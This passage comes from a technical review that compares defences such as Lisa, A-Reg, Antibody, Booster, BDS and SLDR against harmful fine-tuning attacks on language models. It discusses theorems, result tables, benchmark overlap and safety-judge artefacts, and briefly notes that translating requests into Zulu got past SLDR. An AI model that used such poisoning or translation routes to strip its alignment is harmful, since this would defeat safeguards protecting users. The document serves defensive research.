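This follows from the definition of β*, because no fixed choice can beat the best choice in each case. But it assumes the provider knows the risk of every example and the best penalty weight for it. It also treats the examples separately, although they all train the same model weights, so a loose penalty on one example can undo the protection from a strict penalty on another.

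Another theorem allows for errors in the risk score. If q changes by at most L_q per unit of β, and β by at most L_g per unit of s, then using s in place of the true risk changes the average quality by at most

L_q · L_g · E|s − r|.

For the rule above, L_g is 0.8 and L_q is unknown. Goel and colleagues argue that the error is small because their risk scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with human ratings. But rank correlation ignores scale. A score that was always a tenth of the true risk would rank every example correctly, yet would give fully harmful data a β of 0.18 instead of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.22 instead of 9. The bound also compares A-Reg with the same rule given the true risk, and that rule may not be the best one.

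The last theorem explains why a linear probe might suffice. If the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions with the same covariance, the best classifier is linear and its error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the experiments, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. Under the theorem's assumptions, exactly 90% would mean a Δ of 1.8 and an error rate of 18%, so a probe at that level would often apply the wrong penalty. The paper describes all these results as stylised and relies on experiments to measure the size of the benefit.

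Unlike Lisa, A-Reg also needs the starting model's outputs on every training example. Keeping a second copy of the model to compute them doubles the memory. Goel and colleagues instead store the outputs in advance, which takes about 74 GB for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 5,000 examples would need over 1.2 TB.

### Mixed and harmless data

Adaptation should matter more when only some of the data is harmful. Goel and colleagues tested this by adding 1% to 9% harmful examples to Alpaca, again without running Lisa. Even at 1%, SFT raised attack success to 70–93%. Across all ratios and models, attack success averaged 3.9% with A-Reg and 7.4% with Constrained-SFT.

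For three of the five models in this comparison, Constrained-SFT's rate is exactly 4.00 points above A-Reg's in 14 of 15 settings. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a constant gap, so these figures are weak evidence that A-Reg is better.

The average AlpacaEval win rate was 71.3% for SFT, 69.3% for A-Reg and 68.2% for Constrained-SFT. A-Reg was therefore still about two points below SFT. The abstract attributes the trade-off between safety and usefulness to training objectives that do not adapt, but some of the trade-off evidently remains when they do.

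After fine-tuning on harmless GSM8K data, all five models solved more problems with A-Reg than with SFT, by 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points. This is probably because A-Reg changed the models less, since SFT left four of the five worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B solved 79.4% of the problems before fine-tuning, 73.6% after SFT and 77.2% after A-Reg. Higher "task accuracy" on GSM8K therefore does not necessarily mean that a defence helped a modern instruction-tuned model learn from the customer's data.

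### Starting from a hardened model

The Antibody test is closer to the original Lisa experiments because Nguyen and colleagues aligned the models themselves before fine-tuning. During alignment, Antibody looks for model weights at which the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat, so that these examples produce only small gradients later. During fine-tuning, it gives more weight to examples in which the customer's answer has a higher probability under the model, relative to a stock refusal.

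The table gives the harmful score followed by the task accuracy, at a harmful ratio of 0.2. Booster, a defence from the group behind Lisa, works during alignment by limiting how much a step of training on harmful data can lower the loss on that data. In the fourth column, the provider aligns the model with Booster and then fine-tunes it with Lisa.

| Model and task | SFT | Lisa | Booster and Lisa | Antibody |
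|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 36.3 / 92.7 | 22.9 / 92.5 | 2.5 / 91.9 | 1.5 / 93.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 34.6 / 85.4 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 1.7 / 83.5 | 1.2 / 87.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9 / 10.9 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 1.3 / 12.2 | 1.2 / 15.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 39.5 / 61.4 | 11.4 / 57.6 | – | 24.2 / 58.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, SST-2 | 33.9 / 93.3 | 18.5 / 92.9 | 2.2 / 94.2 | 0.8 / 94.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B, AG News | 31.0 / 85.8 | 15.3 / 85.1 | 1.9 / 85.7 | 0.7 / 87.2 |
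| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5 / 64.7 | 3.9 / 63.9 | 1.0 / 69.1 | 0.6 / 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SST-2 | 40.8 / 94.1 | 34.7 / 94.0 | 4.1 / 94.0 | 11.3 / 94.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AG News | 39.9 / 84.5 | 33.3 / 83.8 | 2.9 / 84.8 | 1.9 / 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1 / 56.7 | 13.0 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 57.3 | 0.9 / 57.4 |

Antibody is far safer than Lisa alone on nine of the ten rows, but it also changes the alignment stage, whereas Lisa here starts from an ordinarily aligned model. Booster with Lisa is a fairer comparison. Averaged over the nine rows that have both, Booster with Lisa has a harmful score of 2.1, compared with 2.2 for Antibody, and its task accuracy is about one point lower. A provider that already had a hardened model could therefore use Lisa for fine-tuning and get nearly the same result.

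Starting from the hardened model cuts Lisa's harmful score for Llama-2-7B on SST-2 from 22.9 to 2.5. The Lisa paper reports a similar but smaller effect from combining Lisa with Vaccine. Much of the disagreement between published Lisa scores may therefore come from differences in the starting models.

Lisa does best on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score is less than half of Antibody's at almost the same win rate. AlpacaEval is the only open-ended task in the test, and perhaps the closest to what many customers want. This result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three runs.

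Which defence is safer can also depend on the share of harmful data. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, Booster alone is safer than Lisa alone when 5% of the data is harmful, scoring 1.8 against Lisa's 3.1 (lower is safer). At 25%, Lisa is safer, scoring 8.2 against Booster's 13.5. Booster is built into the starting model and cannot adapt to the customer's data, so its protection probably weakens as harmful gradients accumulate, while Lisa's alignment phases repeatedly realign the model.

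Lisa is weakest on Gemma. Its harmful score on SST-2 is only 6 points below that of SFT, whereas in *Booster* it roughly halved the score for the same model and task. The schedule might explain some of this. If Nguyen and colleagues used the default of 100 alignment steps followed by 900 steps on user data, the Llama and Qwen runs, at about 1,250 steps, ended roughly 150 steps after their second alignment phase. Gemma needed smaller batches to fit in memory and so trained for 2,000 steps, and its run would have ended after a full 900 steps on user data. Stopping soon after an alignment phase favours safety, and a provider could do this deliberately.

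The group also found that the BeaverTails subsets used for alignment, attack and evaluation in several previous studies, including *Booster*, shared examples, and built three separate sets. Lisa still helped with these sets, so its effect does not depend on having seen the test requests. However, all three sets come from the same collection.

Their measurements also cover time and memory. Fine-tuning with Lisa took 0.26 hours, the same as SFT, but needed 53.9 GB of memory instead of 40.1 GB. Aligning the model with SFT had already needed 53.7 GB, so Lisa's peak probably occurs on batches of alignment data, which have longer answers than many customer tasks, with the penalty itself adding only about 0.2 GB. Antibody took 0.46 hours for fine-tuning and 5.8 hours for alignment, compared with one hour for ordinary alignment.

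### Low harmful scores from learning little

Lisa's harmful scores are lowest in the SLDR test, where Lisa often failed to learn the task. SLDR repairs the model after fine-tuning. It trains a small repair adapter on two layers, the one that most increases refusals when scaled up and the one that most reduces them. For each request, it compares the model's internal state with stored examples and switches the adapter on only if the request looks harmful. The unrepaired model handles ordinary task prompts, so SLDR's design almost guarantees that it matches SFT's accuracy.

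Each cell again gives the harmful score and the task accuracy. BDS (Bayesian Data Scheduler) is a fine-tuning defence that uses alignment data to learn a weight for each user example, so that harmful examples count less.

| Model and task | SFT | Lisa | BDS | SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 11.4 / 92.4 | 1.9 / 74.5 | 1.6 / 91.6 | 0.0 / 92.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 14.3 / 83.0 | 1.6 / 70.4 | 2.1 / 81.5 | 0.1 / 83.0 |
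| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12.3 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 76.7 | 1.7 / 75.6 | 0.0 / 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 4.7 / 74.8 | 2.7 / 69.3 | 4.0 / 73.1 | 0.2 / 74.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 5.4 / 92.8 | 0.9 / 73.7 | 1.0 / 93.4 | 0.2 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 3.2 / 94.6 | 1.6 / 93.4 | 3.2 / 94.8 | 0.2 / 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 49.4 / 95.2 | 12.8 / 84.9 | 8.6 / 94.4 | 0.1 / 95.1 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 1.5 and an SST-2 accuracy of 70.6%. Lisa therefore prevented about 96% of the damage that SFT did, but the model gained only 3.9 of a possible 21.8 points of accuracy. The model stayed safe largely because it hardly changed, which is also the effect that a very large ρ has in theory.

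Lisa's accuracy on GSM8K was 4.6 points above SFT's, an apparent exception that probably has the same cause. SFT on this task made the same model worse at mathematics in the A-Reg test, so a defence that keeps the model near its starting point scores higher.

Lisa's low accuracy is probably not necessary for safety under these conditions, since BDS is about as safe on SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B and scores 17 points higher on the task. The low accuracy is also not typical of Lisa, which reached 92.5% on SST-2 with Llama-2-7B in the Antibody test. That test used the same learning rate, number of examples and number of epochs, but a different starting model, and ρ or the allocation may differ too. Either way, a provider could not copy Lisa's settings from one model to another and expect the same balance between safety and accuracy.

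Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also tested some of the defences on requests from other datasets. BDS lowered the harmful score by 86% on BeaverTails, the source of the alignment data, but by only 35% on DirectHarm4, 12% on HarmBench and 25% on HEx-PHI. Lisa was not in this test, but it also relies on alignment data, so its protection might similarly weaken when a request is unlike the provider's examples.

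SLDR did much better there, scoring between 1.0 and 1.8. It did badly when attackers translated requests into Zulu, answering 61.5% of them, though the original aligned model answered 66.8%. Its test for over-refusal used AG News articles, which do not resemble dangerous requests, so the test gives little information about how SLDR handles harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the judge

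If a defence slows learning, its safety score depends on when training stops. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should fix a target for task performance before comparing safety. They did not test Lisa, but their experiments show what can go wrong without such a target.

One study fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA configurations each, and tested each resulting model on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later. For both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended about where it had started. Task accuracy was usually highest after the last epoch, so a customer would most likely choose that checkpoint. A study that stopped after one epoch would have reported damage that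 the customer's final model did not have.

The answer format causes a different problem by inflating harmfulness scores. The science questions in ARC require a single letter, and BoolQ requires a yes or no. Some models trained on these tasks gave the same kind of reply to harmful requests. These replies were useless but harmless, yet Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, marked many of them as unsafe. Across the checkpoints of one Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose with perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another language model), because Llama Guard 3 was classifying incoherent text as harmful.

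This matters for Lisa because SST-2 and AG News also require very short answers, and the SLDR test uses the same judge. A model that has learned to answer everything with "positive" might get a worse safety score than one that has barely learned the task. This probably had little effect in the SLDR test, since SFT on clean SST-2 data raised the harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B only from 1.5 to 1.6, but the effect could be larger with other models or judges.

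The choice of measure can change the size of an effect even when the requests stay the same. When Goel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini with A-Reg on HEx-PHI after the attack, it scored 1.7% for attack success and 13.3% for harmful score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly found that the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of compliance did not agree. A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that contains nothing dangerous.

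Comparing defences at equal task accuracy would mean training Lisa for longer, or lowering ρ, until the model had learned the customer's task. Some existing results are close to such a comparison. In the Antibody test, Lisa's accuracy on SST-2 and AG News is within a point of SFT's on all three models. Its harmful score is lower than SFT's by 13 to 16 points on Llama and Qwen, and by 6 to 7 points on Gemma.
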